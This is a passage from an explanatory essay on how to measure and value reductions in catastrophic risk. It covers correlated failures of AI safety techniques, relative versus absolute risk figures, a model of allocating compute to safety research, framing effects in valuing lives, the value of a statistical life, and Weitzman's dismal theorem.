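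Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this point to techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Many AI companies and researchers now favour "defence in depth", which means using several protections in case some fail. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, their failures are independent, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, its chance is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is 10%, and a single technique with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

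A small shared weakness is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose some condition defeats all ten techniques 1% of the time, and their other failures are independent. The overall chance of failure is then about 1%, a hundred million times the figure for fully independent failures, and adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would barely lower it.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures. One shared failure is an unwillingness to accept the cost or loss of performance that safety requires, which could lead a company to drop several protections together. The comparison is theoretical and includes no measured correlations, so it can't supply the percentages in the first column of the table. But it supports their advice that researchers should often prefer a technique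 that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

### When the baseline is uncertain

So far the baseline has been a known number. When it is uncertain, the usual approach is to average the absolute reduction over the possible baselines. Multiplying the average relative reduction by the average baseline gives the same answer only if the relative reduction and the baseline are uncorrelated.

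Write E[ ] for an expected value. The covariance of *f* and *r* measures whether they tend to be high together. By definition, it is the average product of their distances from their own averages:

Cov(*f*, *r*) = E[(*f* − E[*f*]) × (*r* − E[*r*])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms. Two of them cancel, which leaves:

Cov(*f*, *r*) = E[*f* *r*] − E[*f*] × E[*r*]

Moving the last term to the other side gives the expected absolute reduction:

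E[*f* *r*] = E[*f*] × E[*r*] + Cov(*f*, *r*)

The table compares four safeguards to show how much the covariance can matter. The baseline is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, so its average is 5.05%.

| Relative reduction if the baseline is 10% | Relative reduction if it is 0.1% | Average relative reduction | Expected absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.01 points |
| 2% | 38% | 20% | 0.12 points |
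| 38% | 2% | 20% | 1.90 points |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 points |

The first three safeguards have the same average relative reduction, but the third is worth about 16 times as much as the second. For the second safeguard, the shortcut gives 20% × 5.05% = 1.01 points. The covariance is −0.89 points because this safeguard is most effective where there is little risk to remove, and adding it gives an expected cut of 0.12 points. The second safeguard is therefore worth less than half as much as the fourth, whose average relative reduction is only a quarter as large.

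A single relative figure should weight each world by its baseline risk, which means dividing the expected absolute reduction by the average baseline. For the second safeguard, this gives 0.12 ÷ 5.05, or about 2.4%, instead of 20%.

For AI, there are reasons to expect correlations in both directions. Some protections may work up to a certain level of AI capability and fail beyond it, which is one of the seven failure modes that Dung and Mai list. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, those protections work worst where the baseline risk is highest, and the covariance is negative. Tests on today's systems could then show a large relative reduction that mostly applies to futures where the baseline risk is lower.

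*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a rule that is meant to have the opposite property. When doing AI research, companies would use only AI models that finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. The group's modelling suggests that this rule would slow progress most if AI would otherwise improve very fast, which the group considers the more dangerous case. The group adds that people who doubt such rapid progress might accept the rule because they would expect it to change little. The covariance would be positive if slowing progress lowers risk, but that is a further assumption because the modelling concerns speed.

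### Gan's model of safety compute

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the same policy can produce a larger absolute cut in risk in one scenario and a larger relative cut in another. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power ("compute") among making its AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. At "full speed" the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Over 18 months, the company's AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

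Gan works with a hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. One part of it builds up with the time spent at each level of capability, and another with each step to a higher level. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the whole hazard by *e*^(−*S*). Raising *S* by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves all later hazard. Adding up the hazard over the 18 months gives a total, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is:

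*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

The policy moves compute from customers to safety research early, so that the resulting knowledge protects against as much of the later danger as possible. Safety research begins with more than a third of the company's compute and drops back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months than they otherwise would have. The table shows the results for six baselines, with reductions calculated from Gan's figures.

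| Baseline risk | Risk with the policy | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points | 48% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 4.7 points | 47% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 11.2 points | 45% |
| 60% | 37.6% | 22.4 points | 37% |
| 75% | 51.0% | 24.0 points | 32% |
| 90% | 69.4% | 20.6 points | 23% |

Gan's two main cases have baselines of 75% and 25%. The policy lowers the first to 51% and the second to 14%. The absolute reduction is about twice as large in the first case, but the relative reduction is larger in the second.

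*H* falls by about 48.5% in every row. When risk is low, *P* is almost equal to *H*, so halving *H* nearly halves *P*. When risk is high, many of the worlds that avoid a catastrophe at one point have one later, so the same cut in hazard prevents a smaller fraction of catastrophes. For the same reason, the absolute reduction peaks at a baseline of about 75% and is smaller at 90%.

Counting survival instead of catastrophe reverses the relative ranking. At a baseline risk of 75%, the policy nearly doubles the chance of avoiding catastrophe, from 25% to 49%. At a baseline of 25%, it raises that chance by about 15%, from 75% to 86%. Colnet and colleagues quote a 1958 medical article on the choice of "whether we shall count the failures or the successes". At each baseline, the absolute change is the same size whether we count catastrophe or survival.

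Gan states explicitly that all these risk figures are scenario inputs or follow from them, and that none is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, which gave it "for the sake of example", along with 40% for the risk under stricter regulation. Gan interprets the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The policy would lower the risk from 75% to 58% if the pause would have brought it down only to 50%, and to 43% if the pause would have brought it down to 30%.

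The 48.5% is also constant because Gan assumes, for each new baseline, that the pause would remove the same proportion of the hazard, and refits the model to match. But a world might be dangerous because safety research is difficult there, in which case the pause would have a smaller relative effect where the baseline is higher.

Under Gan's assumption, the baseline doesn't affect whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, which is the model's central question. It is better to take the compute from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute once the 18 months are over, and this threshold is the same in all six rows. A higher baseline raises the hazard by the same proportion under every policy, so their ranking stays the same. But Gan fixes the size of the sacrifice in advance. The economist Charles Jones has modelled how much to spend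 on reducing AI risk, and that amount does depend on the baseline.

The productivity of safety research can change which source of compute is better to draw on. Under the main assumptions, moving a unit of compute from capability research to safety research lowers the hazard by 25% more than moving a unit from customers, because slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, moving the unit from customers lowers the hazard more, because slower progress then mainly adds months of exposure to each level of danger.

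A safeguard can even increase risk, which makes its relative reduction negative. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper, looks at rules that restrict capability research to 7.7% of compute. If safety research achieves nothing, these rules raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that takes safety compute only from customers would leave the risk unchanged in that case, so someone who doubts that safety research works has a reason to prefer this rule.

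### When to report the relative figure

It is better to report a relative figure when it carries over from one setting to another and people disagree about the baseline. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, one group put the risk at 0.12% and another put it at 20%. If both accept that a safeguard removes a fifth of the risk, the first group can calculate a reduction of 0.024 percentage points and the second a reduction of 4 percentage points. A single absolute figure based on a baseline between the two would be wrong in both groups' view.

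Whether the relative figure carries over is an empirical question. Zaitoon and colleagues think it usually does, and the medical guideline *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* takes the same view. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* that critics have challenged the arguments for this general claim. One reason is that the standard statistical tests are expected to detect variation between studies more often in absolute differences than in odds ratios, a common relative measure.

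Cancer screening provides a counterexample. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* discusses a reanalysis of a trial that invited some people to have a colonoscopy. Some participants already had cancer when the trial began. Depending on how many of them the reanalysis left out, the risk in the invited group ranged from 48% to 82% of the risk in the uninvited group, but the absolute difference did not change.

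A simpler example shows why. If an unscreened group has 10 cancers and a screened group of the same size has 8, screening has reduced cancers by 20%. If 6 of the cancers in each group were present from the start, excluding them leaves 4 and 2, a 50% reduction. The difference is 2 cases both times, because screening could not have prevented the excluded cases.

Colnet and colleagues give a general reason to expect stable ratios in some cases and not in others. If a treatment prevents a fixed fraction of the harm that would otherwise occur, the relative reduction stays the same as the baseline changes. A treatment that causes harm acts more like a round of Russian roulette, which multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 5/6. A person with a 10% risk of death from other causes would end up at 25%, an increase of 150%, while a person with a 70% risk would end up at 75%, an increase of only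 7%. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a safeguard's side effects raise risk by the same percentage everywhere.

The percentage by which an AI safeguard reduces risk depends on which risk is being measured. For example, a filter that halves a 1% risk of catastrophic misuse removes about a quarter of the total risk for someone who puts the separate risk of AI escaping human control at 1%, but about a twentieth for someone who puts it at 9%. In both cases, the absolute reduction is about half a percentage point and the risk of misuse falls by 50%. Readers can apply a reported "50% reduction in the risk of misuse" to their own estimate of that risk, whatever they believe about loss of control, while "a 25% reduction in AI risk" is useful only to those who share the developer's view of both risks.

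## Do people value a risk cut differently when it is described differently?

In many experiments, people value the same risk cut differently when it is described differently. They tend to value saving a given number of lives more when those lives are a larger share of the lives at risk, and they find a treatment more persuasive when they read its relative effect instead of its absolute effect. Since a safeguard's value depends on the absolute reduction, either tendency could lead people to pay too much for one measure and too little for another.

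Baron (1997) reports two experiments in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*. In the first, people said how much they would pay for government medical insurance against certain diseases. They offered less when more patients would remain uncured, even though the number of cures was the same.

In the second, people decided how much of an imaginary government windfall to spend on reducing various risks. Baron described the reductions either as percentages or as numbers of lives saved. A 10% cut should be worth more for a common disease than for a rare one, while saving 100 people should be worth the same for both. Participants knew that some of the risks were more common than others, but the description they read did not affect how much they would spend. Baron suggests that people generally confuse proportions with differences.

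### Saving a larger share of a smaller group

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) includes a study in which 54 American students imagined being officials of a small country and rated two programmes to bring clean water to Rwandan refugees, who were dying of disease in camps in Zaire. One programme would serve a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000, and each would save 4,500 lives. The students compared each programme with unrelated spending on roads or jobs, on a scale from −6 (strong preference for the alternative) to +6 (strong preference for the refugees). The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one.

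In the second study, 162 students decided whether to send a plane with equipment that would keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. The plane would meet an extra 45% of a small camp's need for clean water but an extra 2% of a large camp's. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp was small and 59% when it was large. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

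The plane's equipment was either certain to work or had a 60% chance of working, which would lower the expected number of people saved from 1,500 to 900. The lower chance reduced the average rating of the plane's benefit only from 5.67 to 5.33 on a scale from 0 to 8. The average rating was 6.46 for a small camp and 4.54 for a large one, although the number of people saved was the same.

In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. Most (65%) required it to save more lives when the disease killed more people. The table gives the median answers for this group.

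| Deaths from the disease last year | Lives the treatment must save | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% |

Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of only 100. The grant works out at $100 per life if the treatment must save 100,000 people and $100,000 per life if it must save 100. Both figures are far below the $14.2 million per life that American transport regulators use, so it is hard to read the answers as considered judgments of what a life is worth.

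When the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, they chose differently. More than 60% ranked them by lives saved, and about 16% by the share of deaths prevented.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues attribute the pattern to "psychophysical numbing": lives saved may seem to matter less against a larger death toll, much as a candle makes less difference in a bright room than in a dark one. They cite an experiment in which the perceived size of a war grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so ten times as many deaths made a war seem only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived size almost proportional to the number of deaths.

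Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, found a similar preference with road deaths. One programme would save all 25 people who die each year at a certain interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 51% rated the first higher and 15% rated the second higher. Another 41 people compared the two directly, which made it obvious that both would save the same number of lives, and 51% still thought the first more important.

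Jenni and Loewenstein studied why people spend so much to rescue an identified victim, such as a child trapped in a well. They concluded that the main reason may be that the victim is the only person in the group at risk, so a rescue can save the whole group. More vivid descriptions of a victim did not make people more willing to help.

### How well the finding has held up

In the largest replication, *Numbing or sensitization* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the two refugee studies in five rounds with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The study with the plane replicated both times. The study that compared each camp with roads or jobs failed to replicate all three times, and people preferred to save the smaller share. Ziano and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including how people made the comparison and a wish to put their own country first. The effect seems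 to depend on how researchers ask the question, so its direction isn't safe to assume in a new setting.

The preference for saving a higher proportion also weakens when it would save fewer lives. Mata (2016), in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, gave 100 psychology students choices such as saving all 10 people in a small burning house or 10 of the 100 in a large one. They chose the higher proportion 62% of the time when both options saved 10 people, but 35% of the time when the alternative was to save 11 of the 100. The students who still chose the higher proportion tended to answer faster and to do worse on a separate task about the odds of drawing a winning ball, which suggests they had not thought the problem through.

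A third of choices is still a lot when each means saving one fewer life, and the loss can be larger. Mata cites work by Bartels (2006) in which people preferred saving 225 out of 300 people to saving 230 out of 920, even though that meant saving five fewer. When asked afterwards, people in those experiments tended to agree that the number of lives should decide, but they had not chosen that way.

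### Is a high proportion a sign that a measure works?

People may have good reason to pay attention to proportions. They may find a claim that a programme will prevent 25 of 25 deaths more believable than a claim that it will prevent 25 of 50,000, because a drop of 25 in 50,000 would be hard to detect in the national statistics. Jenni and Loewenstein accept that their first study did not rule out this explanation.

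In their second study, they asked 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport about barriers and a footbridge that would prevent two pedestrian deaths a year at one junction. The measures and the place were the same for everyone, but they described the two deaths as 2 of 4 at that junction, 2 of 112 in the region or 2 of 1,700 in the state. People gave the project a higher priority when the two deaths were set against a smaller total, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

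In the refugee studies, too, people may have had practical reasons to favor the smaller camp, because a little clean water in a huge, desperate camp might start a riot or fail to stop an infection from spreading. Only one of the 54 students in the first study mentioned riots. Seven mentioned infection, and several of them gave it as a reason to help the larger camp.

The defence works when the effect of a measure is in doubt, because a high proportion can then be evidence about how many lives the measure will save. Once that number is known, the proportion provides no further useful information. The proportion also depends on an arbitrary choice of group, as the junction example shows. Jenni and Loewenstein compare a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population with one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Both kill the same number of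 people, so a policy that treated them differently would be hard to justify. They make a possible exception for groups that matter in themselves, such as a family or a small community.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have tested wording more directly. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast cancer screening, which sounds very effective if women are told it "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%" and less effective if they are told it prevents one death among 1,000 women. Both descriptions fit a fall from 4 deaths per 1,000 to 3.

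A third format is the number needed to treat, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the absolute reduction, so here it is 1,000.

The main evidence on these formats comes from *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies. Cochrane is a network that assesses medical research. The table shows how many standard deviations higher people scored with the first format in each pair than with the second.

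| Formats compared | Understanding | Perceived size of the benefit | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative and absolute | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative and number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute and number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person who read the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. People understood the two figures about equally well. The review found no differences between health professionals and consumers. But none of its comparisons measured what people went on to do, and it rates the evidence as moderate quality.

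Some of the framing effect may be a reasonable response to missing information. If a reader is told only of a "50% reduction" and guesses that the baseline is 20% when it is 2%, they will expect a large benefit. Marcatto, Rolison and Ferrante (2013), in *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, point out that earlier studies of physicians had left out the baseline.

The same problem affects a result in *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*, which asked general practitioners to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take a drug for ten years. Of those told that the drug would halve the risk of cardiovascular death, 68% said they would take it. Of those told that it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, 18% did. Both descriptions halve the risk, from 2% to 1% in the second case, but only the second group could tell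 how small the risk was. The second wording also described survival instead of death, so we can't attribute the gap of 50 percentage points to the relative figure alone.

In more recent studies, other changes of format also affected how people responded to risk. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, a systematic review, includes a study in which people who saw their risk as a ratio worried more than those who saw a percentage, and were more likely to plan lifestyle changes. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived a risk as lowest when it was shown as a percentage and highest when it was shown as "1 in *x*". In a randomised trial, *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, adding the words "very low risk" beside the number raised willingness to be vaccinated by 3 percentage points.

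### Paying for larger and smaller cuts

*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reviews evidence that people often respond to the kind of benefit more than to its size. In a study of car safety devices by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people would pay on average only 20% more to cut their risk of a road injury by 12 in 100,000 than to cut it by 4 in 100,000. If people respond this way, surveys of what they would pay for safety will give unreliable prices.

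For such small risks, a cut three times as large should be worth about three times as much. Baron illustrates the problem with payments of $100 for the smaller cut and $120 for the larger. Dividing each payment by the change in risk gives the implied value of preventing one injury:

$100 ÷ 4/100,000 = $2.5 million

$120 ÷ 12/100,000 = $1 million

If answers about fatal risks follow the same pattern, a VSL from a survey depends heavily on the size of the risk cut the researchers asked about, so an agency could not safely apply it to a rule that removes a different amount of risk. This objection is separate from Viscusi's complaint about publication bias and would remain even if journals published every survey. It doesn't directly affect the American transport figure, which comes from wages.

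Baron considers several explanations for this insensitivity to quantity. One is limited budgets, but a household that would pay $100 for the first cut could usually afford close to $300 for the second. Another is that people treat the question as a request for a donation and pay for the satisfaction of giving, which fits poorly with a safety device for one's own car. Baron and a colleague also told people that the size of the benefit was fixed and that their answers would only help decide whether to provide it, but this did not make the answers more sensitive to quantity.

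In 1993, an expert panel convened by a US government agency recommended asking people whether they would pay a stated price, yes or no. In the main test that Baron cites, this did not make answers more sensitive to quantity. People asked to name a sum would pay 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one, while people asked yes-or-no questions would pay 34% more. Defenders of these surveys reply that better-designed ones are more sensitive to quantity, or that insensitivity doesn't always mean the measurement is faulty. Baron's evidence dates from the mid-1990s and earlier, so it can't show how well later surveys perform.

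### Officials, experts and AI

Cochrane found no studies of policy makers in a search that ran to October 2007, and in the refugee experiments students played the officials. Doctors are the most studied experts, and the lack of a difference between them and the public suggests that professional training does little to protect people from being swayed by how a risk cut is described.

These experiments concerned refugees, road deaths, diseases and drugs, so applying them to AI safeguards is an extrapolation. It is worth taking seriously partly because *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, warns that relative reductions seem larger than absolute ones especially when the baseline is small. Short-term estimates of catastrophic AI risk can be very small, like the Forecasting Research Institute's 0.08% by 2030. A safeguard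 that removed half of that risk could be described as halving the risk of catastrophe, as lowering it by 0.04 percentage points, or as raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99.92% to 99.96%.

Giving the risk with and without the safeguard would let readers work out both the relative and absolute risk reductions. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions*, a trial about cholesterol drugs, cites a review in which patients judged a treatment's effect more accurately from the risks with and without treatment than from the relative reduction.

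## Can the value of a statistical life be applied to a catastrophe?

The value of a statistical life (VSL) can give a reasonable price for a catastrophe if each person's chance of dying in it is small and the payment is small compared with what people consume over a lifetime. Otherwise, it can be wrong by a large factor. Economists estimate the VSL from small, independent risks of death, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of dying at work. A catastrophe exposes everyone to the same risk at once, and that risk may be far larger.

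### Why willingness to pay can't keep up with the risk

At the American transport figure of $14.2 million, removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $142,000 to each person, more than most Americans earn in a year. By the same arithmetic, saving all 340 million Americans from certain death would be worth $4.8 quadrillion, more than 150 years of the country's output. Martin and Pindyck (2020) warn in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that the VSL is a local measure, meaning that it applies to small changes in risk, and that summing it across a whole country may not give a sensible total.

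Willingness to pay grows more slowly than the risk because people have limited wealth, and each dollar they give up is a greater sacrifice than the last. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) calls this the "high-payment" effect. In its example, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but a typical individual who bore the whole 10% risk would hardly spend $1 million to remove it.

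A simple model shows how quickly the gap opens. Let *C* be a person's lifetime consumption, with a normal level of 1, and let their utility (a measure of well-being) be 8 − 1/*C* if they live and zero if they die. Normal utility is then 7, and a little extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1, so the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption. That is about the average of the estimates that Martin and Pindyck cite. A person with a probability *p* of dying has an expected utility of 7 × (1 − *p*). If they give up a share *m* of their consumption to remove the risk, their utility is 8 − 1/(1 − *m*). The most they would pay is the share that makes the two equal:

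*m* = 1 − 1/(1 + 7*p*)

Martin and Pindyck derive the same formula from slightly different assumptions. The table compares its results with the price based on the VSL and with the smallest payment that would persuade the same person to accept the risk. All amounts are shares of normal lifetime consumption.

| Risk of death | Price at the VSL | Most they would pay to remove it | Least they would accept to bear it |
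|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% | 58% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% | 350% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% | no sum is enough |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) still works fairly well for a 1% risk that people face once, provided they can spread the payment over their lives. Martin and Pindyck put an American's lifetime consumption at roughly $1.6 million, so a payment of $142,000 is about 9% of it. If people faced the 1% risk every year, they could not afford that payment every year. For a 10% risk, the VSL overstates what people would pay by about 70%.

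The last column shows the opposite trend because it measures how much people would have to be paid to accept a risk. In this model, no payment can make up for a risk of death above 12.5%, because even unlimited wealth raises a person's utility only from 7 to 8. Another utility function would move that threshold, but Pratt and Zeckhauser also note that the effect of wealth reverses when people receive money for a risk instead of paying to avoid it. For large risks, then, the price depends heavily on whether the public must pay for its own safety or a company must pay the public for endangering it.

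Using data on health and insurance spending, Hugonnier and colleagues estimated a VSL of about $8.4 million, but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite this estimate, but suggest that people might pay much more than the VSL to escape certain death. People can't pay more than they own or can borrow, so for most of them the amount has to be far below the VSL.

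### The "dead-anyway" effect

A person with a high baseline risk of death will pay more for a given reduction in that risk, because someone who will probably die has little reason to save money. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect.

Let *w* be a person's wealth and *u*(*w*) their utility if they live, and suppose that they place no value on money they leave behind. With a baseline probability of death *p*, their expected utility is:

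(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*)

Lowering *p* by a small amount d*p* raises expected utility by *u*(*w*) × d*p*. Giving up a small sum d*w* lowers it by (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*) × d*w*, where *u*′(*w*) is the utility of one more dollar to a living person. The largest acceptable payment makes the gain and the loss equal, and dividing that payment by the change in risk gives the VSL:

VSL = d*w*/d*p* = *u*(*w*) / ((1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*))

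The factor (1 − *p*) is there because the person misses the money only if they survive. A baseline risk of 10% raises the VSL by about 11% compared with a baseline near zero, from $14.2 million to $15.8 million. A baseline of 50% doubles it, and a baseline of 90% multiplies it by ten.

People's intuitions don't follow this logic. In a thought experiment that Zeckhauser devised and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed in 1979, people are forced to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun. They value going from one bullet to none more than going from four to three, though both changes lower the chance of death by about 17 percentage points. Yet a rational player who places no value on bequests should sacrifice up to a third of their utility to go from four bullets to three, and only up to a sixth to go from one to none.

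#### Heirs, insurance and public money

The effect weakens if people care about their heirs. When a dollar is worth as much to a person's heirs as it would be to that person alive, the baseline makes no difference. Insurance can also remove the effect. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes there are no markets for annuities and life insurance. An annuity lets a person trade wealth they would leave at death for a higher income while they live, so less of their money would be wasted if they died. Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves proved that, with complete and fair markets of this kind, a group's total willingness to pay does not depend on how the risk is spread among its members.

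Neither qualification matters much for extinction, because it would leave no heirs or insurers. The simple formula therefore fits extinction better than it fits most ordinary hazards.

Governments have a reason to correct for the effect when they compare groups. Suppose one group of patients has a 50% risk of death and another has a 2% risk. People in the first group might pay about twice as much for a cut of one percentage point, but only because their own money is likely to be useless to them, a reason that doesn't apply to taxpayers' money. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that people who did not yet know which group they would be in, and who expected equal wealth, would want the last dollar spent on each group to buy the same reduction in risk.

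This correction does not remove the effect when a catastrophe threatens everyone equally, because the taxpayers would die too. A 10% risk of extinction lowers the expected value of everyone's money by 10%, so society should pay about 11% more for a small absolute reduction in risk than it would if the baseline risk were near zero.

Analysts can usually ignore an error of that size because it is tiny compared with the disagreement over the baseline itself. Martin and Pindyck set the baseline to zero in their work on pandemics because even a severe pandemic gives each person a small chance of dying. The adjustment matters for those who think catastrophe is likely. In Gan's scenario with a 75% baseline, a small cut in risk would be worth four times as much per percentage point as at a baseline near zero.

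The two effects conflict when a measure makes a large cut in a high baseline risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a person who can lower a 25% risk of death to 18.75%. In their model, the VSL at that baseline implies a payment of 40% of the person's wealth, but the most the person would pay is 31%. They also vary how many people in a population of 100 share a risk that will kill one person on average. Total willingness to pay for removing a tenth of the risk is highest when one person bears all of it, but for removing a quarter, the total is highest when everyone shares the risk equally.

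### Are many deaths at once worse than the same number apart?

Standard cost-benefit analysis multiplies the expected number of deaths by the VSL, so it makes no difference whether people die together or separately. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three hazards: a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people will die, a 50% chance that 400 will die, and the certain death of 200. Each has an expected toll of 200 deaths, so at $14.2 million per death, eliminating any one of them would be worth $2.84 billion. Sunstein would give priority to the first because he thinks losing 200 million people is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200.

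In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) call people catastrophe-averse if, given two risks with the same expected number of deaths, they prefer the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. People who prefer the wider spread are "catastrophe-accepting". Of the 19 sets of results the paper lists, 13 showed catastrophe acceptance, three showed aversion and three were mixed.

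In one of these studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents would be worse. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents. The few signs of aversion to large accidents came from studies such as one of 22 senior French officials and another about electricity generation. In the latter, people focused on how many people a nuclear accident would kill and neglected its probability.

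Much of the apparent acceptance may reflect a concern for fairness. Keller and Sarin asked 53 people how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Giving everyone the same dose would leave each with a 10% risk of death. Giving it all to half of them would leave that half with a 5% risk and the others with 15%. The expected toll is 10 deaths either way, but equal shares produce a slightly wider spread of possible tolls. All but one participant chose equal shares, but it's hard to believe they did so because they wanted a wider spread. When researchers asked which option was fairer, the answers almost exactly matched the choices.

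The way options are worded also affects which one people choose. In a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of participants chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programmes were described by the number who would die, 78% chose the gamble.

There are also principled reasons to prefer that people share a fate. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that if one of four planes is defective and nobody knows which, a family of four should fly together. Flying together doesn't change each member's chance of survival, but it makes it much less likely that some will be left to mourn the others. Taken to its limit, the argument would count the absence of mourners as a point in favour of human extinction. Few people would accept that, partly because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

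These studies give no good basis for adding a premium to the VSL for large disasters, but they are also weak evidence against one, because the choices were hypothetical and most involved fewer than 1,000 lives. Some writers add a premium on their own judgment. The judge Richard Posner used a VSL of $28 million, which the wage data don't support, to reflect the horror of extinction. He multiplied it by an assumed population of 12 billion in 2100 and valued preventing extinction at $336 quadrillion.

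### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In some models of catastrophe, the expected loss is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how this can happen in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and the result became known as the dismal theorem.

Suppose each outcome in a list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely, its contribution to the expected loss is a tenth as large, and the total is finite. If each is only five times less likely, the contributions double at every step and the total grows without limit. In the second case, the distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail". Formally, Weitzman calls a tail fat if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

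The theorem needs losses that can grow without limit as well as a fat tail. Weitzman's losses come from a standard kind of utility function, in which the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The tail is fat because people have observed too few extreme events to know how unlikely they are. He used 22 climate studies, and allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, to estimate the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5% and above 20°C at about 1%. He described these figures as wildly uncertain.

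An infinite expected loss can't be used to set a budget, because it would justify spending everything on any hazard that had one. Weitzman limits the loss with something like a VSL for civilisation, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. He presumes that this value is very large, and his results depend on it. Wage studies can't supply it, so applying the theorem still requires some other way to price a catastrophe.

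Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In another paper, Nordhaus traces the infinite loss to fat tails combined with unlimited exposure. Placing a finite value on human survival caps the loss from extinction, so the expected loss is finite however fat the tail is. According to Rheinberger and Treich, much of the later debate was about Weitzman's choice of utility function. Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version.

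The basic idea holds despite the criticism. An analyst can leave out the most extreme outcomes and still get nearly the right answer when the tail is thin, but leaving them out can be a serious mistake when the tail is fat, even if the loss has a ceiling. In the example where the contributions double, the worst outcome on any finite list accounts for more than half of the total.

### Why catastrophes can't be valued one at a time

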